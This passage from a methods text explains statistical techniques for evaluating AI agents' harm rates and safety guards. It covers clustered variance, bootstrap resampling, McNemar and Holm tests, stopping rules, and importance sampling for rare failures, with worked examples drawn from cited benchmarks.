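The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between templates. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it for agent tests. Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean runs, 30 from each of 100 templates, and the ICC is 0.2. These runs provide about as much information as 440 independent runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.7% rather than 0.1%. More repeats of the same templates could not raise the effective number of runs above 500. The developer would also have to take the ICC from another test or assume it, because clean runs contain no variation from which to calculate it.

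When the results do vary, the tester can widen the interval to match. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, derives 600 requests from 60 originals and enlarges the variance of the mean score to account for this:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers all pairs of different requests i and j with the same original. Here s is a request's score and s̄ is the mean score. If requests from one original tend to score high or low together, the sum is positive and the interval widens.

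Another method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies between them. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent agents break rules, resamples whole scenarios so that related runs stay together.

These corrections account for runs that share a task, but runs can also share an agent model. If every run uses the same model, even 100,000 varied tasks provide evidence about only one model. Repeating a run with the same random seed may add no evidence, since it can produce an exact copy.

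### Testing paired yes/no outcomes

The gain from pairing depends on the covariance, which measures how far the two results rise and fall together across tasks:

variance of the difference = variance with guard + variance without guard − 2 × covariance

In the earlier invented example, 40 of 1,000 tasks ended in harm without the guard and 12 with it.

| | Harm with guard | No harm with guard |
|---|---|---|
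| Harm without guard | 10 | 30 |
| No harm without guard | 2 | 958 |

The drop in harm is 2.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.56 points. If the guarded and unguarded runs had used different tasks, the standard error would be 0.71 points, and matching the precision of the paired test would take about 1.6 times as many tasks.

McNemar's test checks whether such a drop could be due to chance. It uses only the 32 tasks whose result changed, leaving out the 968 with the same result both times. If the guard had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 2 would then occur about once in 4 million tests.

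With 100 tasks and the same rates, the tester might find three changes, all in the guard's favour. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 25% of the time, so this would be weak evidence. If all the changes go the same way, it takes at least six to bring that probability below 5%. In OSGuard's live test on 45 tasks, two tasks were unsafe only without the guard and none were unsafe only with it, which gives a probability of 50%.

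McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, but *Unfinished-Bench* uses it on pairs drawn from two variants of each scenario, which may not be independent. The paper's bootstrap intervals keep the variants together, so they are a safer guide to the uncertainty.

### Comparing many guards

If a developer runs independent tests on 20 useless guards and accepts any result with a p-value below 5%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one guard will seem to work. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the guard has no effect. *SOCpilot* (2026), which studies language models that help respond to security incidents, uses the Holm correction, which makes the standard stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

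Suppose three guards have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, and that guard passes. It compares the next with 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025, and stops because 0.030 is too large. Only one guard passes, although each would have passed at the 0.05 threshold if tested alone. ReplayRCA's ranking of diagnosing models was likewise not statistically significant after such a correction.

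Choosing the best of several candidates also makes it look better than it is. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes three attempts to improve a coding agent. Each time, the researchers compared several versions with the unchanged agent, picked the leader and tested it again in new runs.

| Leader | Solved in the first comparison (leader / unchanged agent) | Solved in the new runs (leader / unchanged agent) |
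|---|---|---|
| First | 25 / 19 of 96 | 62 / 63 of 288 |
| Second | 22 / 21 of 96 | 101 / 103 of 512 |
| Third | 25 / 20 of 96 | 118 / 97 of 512 |

Two of the three leaders lost their lead. The third gained 4.1 percentage points, but its p-value was above 0.0083, the significance threshold after dividing by three. Most of that gain came from three code repositories that held 27 of the 128 tasks. A developer who picks a guard from a long list should likewise measure its effect again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

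### Deciding when to stop

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one causes a similar problem, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it.

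The new limit builds on the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.6%. On real traces from coding agents, the new limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and even than one that allows only a single check.

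This helps a developer decide when to stop looking for new problems, but it does not put an upper bound on the total harm rate. Failures of a known kind no longer count, on the assumption that the developer can fix or plan for them.

### Testing rare scenarios more often

Testing is cheaper if the tester knows where harm is likely. The tester can run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use, then give each result a smaller weight:

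estimated harm rate = (1/n) × sum of Yᵢ × P(zᵢ) ÷ Q(zᵢ)

Yᵢ is 1 if run i ends in harm and 0 otherwise, zᵢ is its scenario, P is how often that scenario occurs in use, and Q is how often it occurs in the test. This applies the idea of reweighting logged runs to scenarios instead of the agent's actions.

Suppose 1% of invoices arrive with new bank details, and the guarded agent pays a fraudster in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The overall harm rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no harm. If half of 1,000 test invoices have new bank details instead, the tester can expect 10 harms. Each has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02%, which matches the overall harm rate.

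However, the tester does not know in advance that the other invoices are harmless. With 500 clean runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on their harm rate, which is 30 times the estimate for the whole test. Oversampling therefore makes it easier to measure a known danger but leaves fewer runs for finding unknown ones.

The weights also depend on P. If 3% of invoices in real use have new bank details instead of 1%, the true harm rate is 0.06%, and extra test runs would not reveal the mistake. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) suggests using deployment logs and incident reports, among other sources, to choose scenarios according to how often they occur and how serious a failure would be.

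*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find the scenarios to oversample. The program starts with random versions of a school maths problem and repeatedly shifts towards the names and numbers that lead to wrong answers. It mixes in some ordinary sampling so that no single failure gets an extreme weight. In one problem, about 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision.

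### Estimating rare responses to one request

Rare harm can come from chance in how a model responds as well as from unusual requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

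To avoid so much sampling, the researchers adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from this altered model and multiply each harmful result by

probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The average estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

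The estimates also varied with wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but one rewording raised it to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to how often the model responds harmfully in actual use.

Angell and colleagues tested single responses, not agents that act over many steps. Their method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to judge harm. Long runs are harder because the weights become unstable, as they do when logged runs are reweighted. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control this instability by training the altered model to produce the rare event more often without moving too far from the original. For one type of event with probabilities between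 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But the events were simple enough to check independently, such as whether particular pieces of text appeared, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters.
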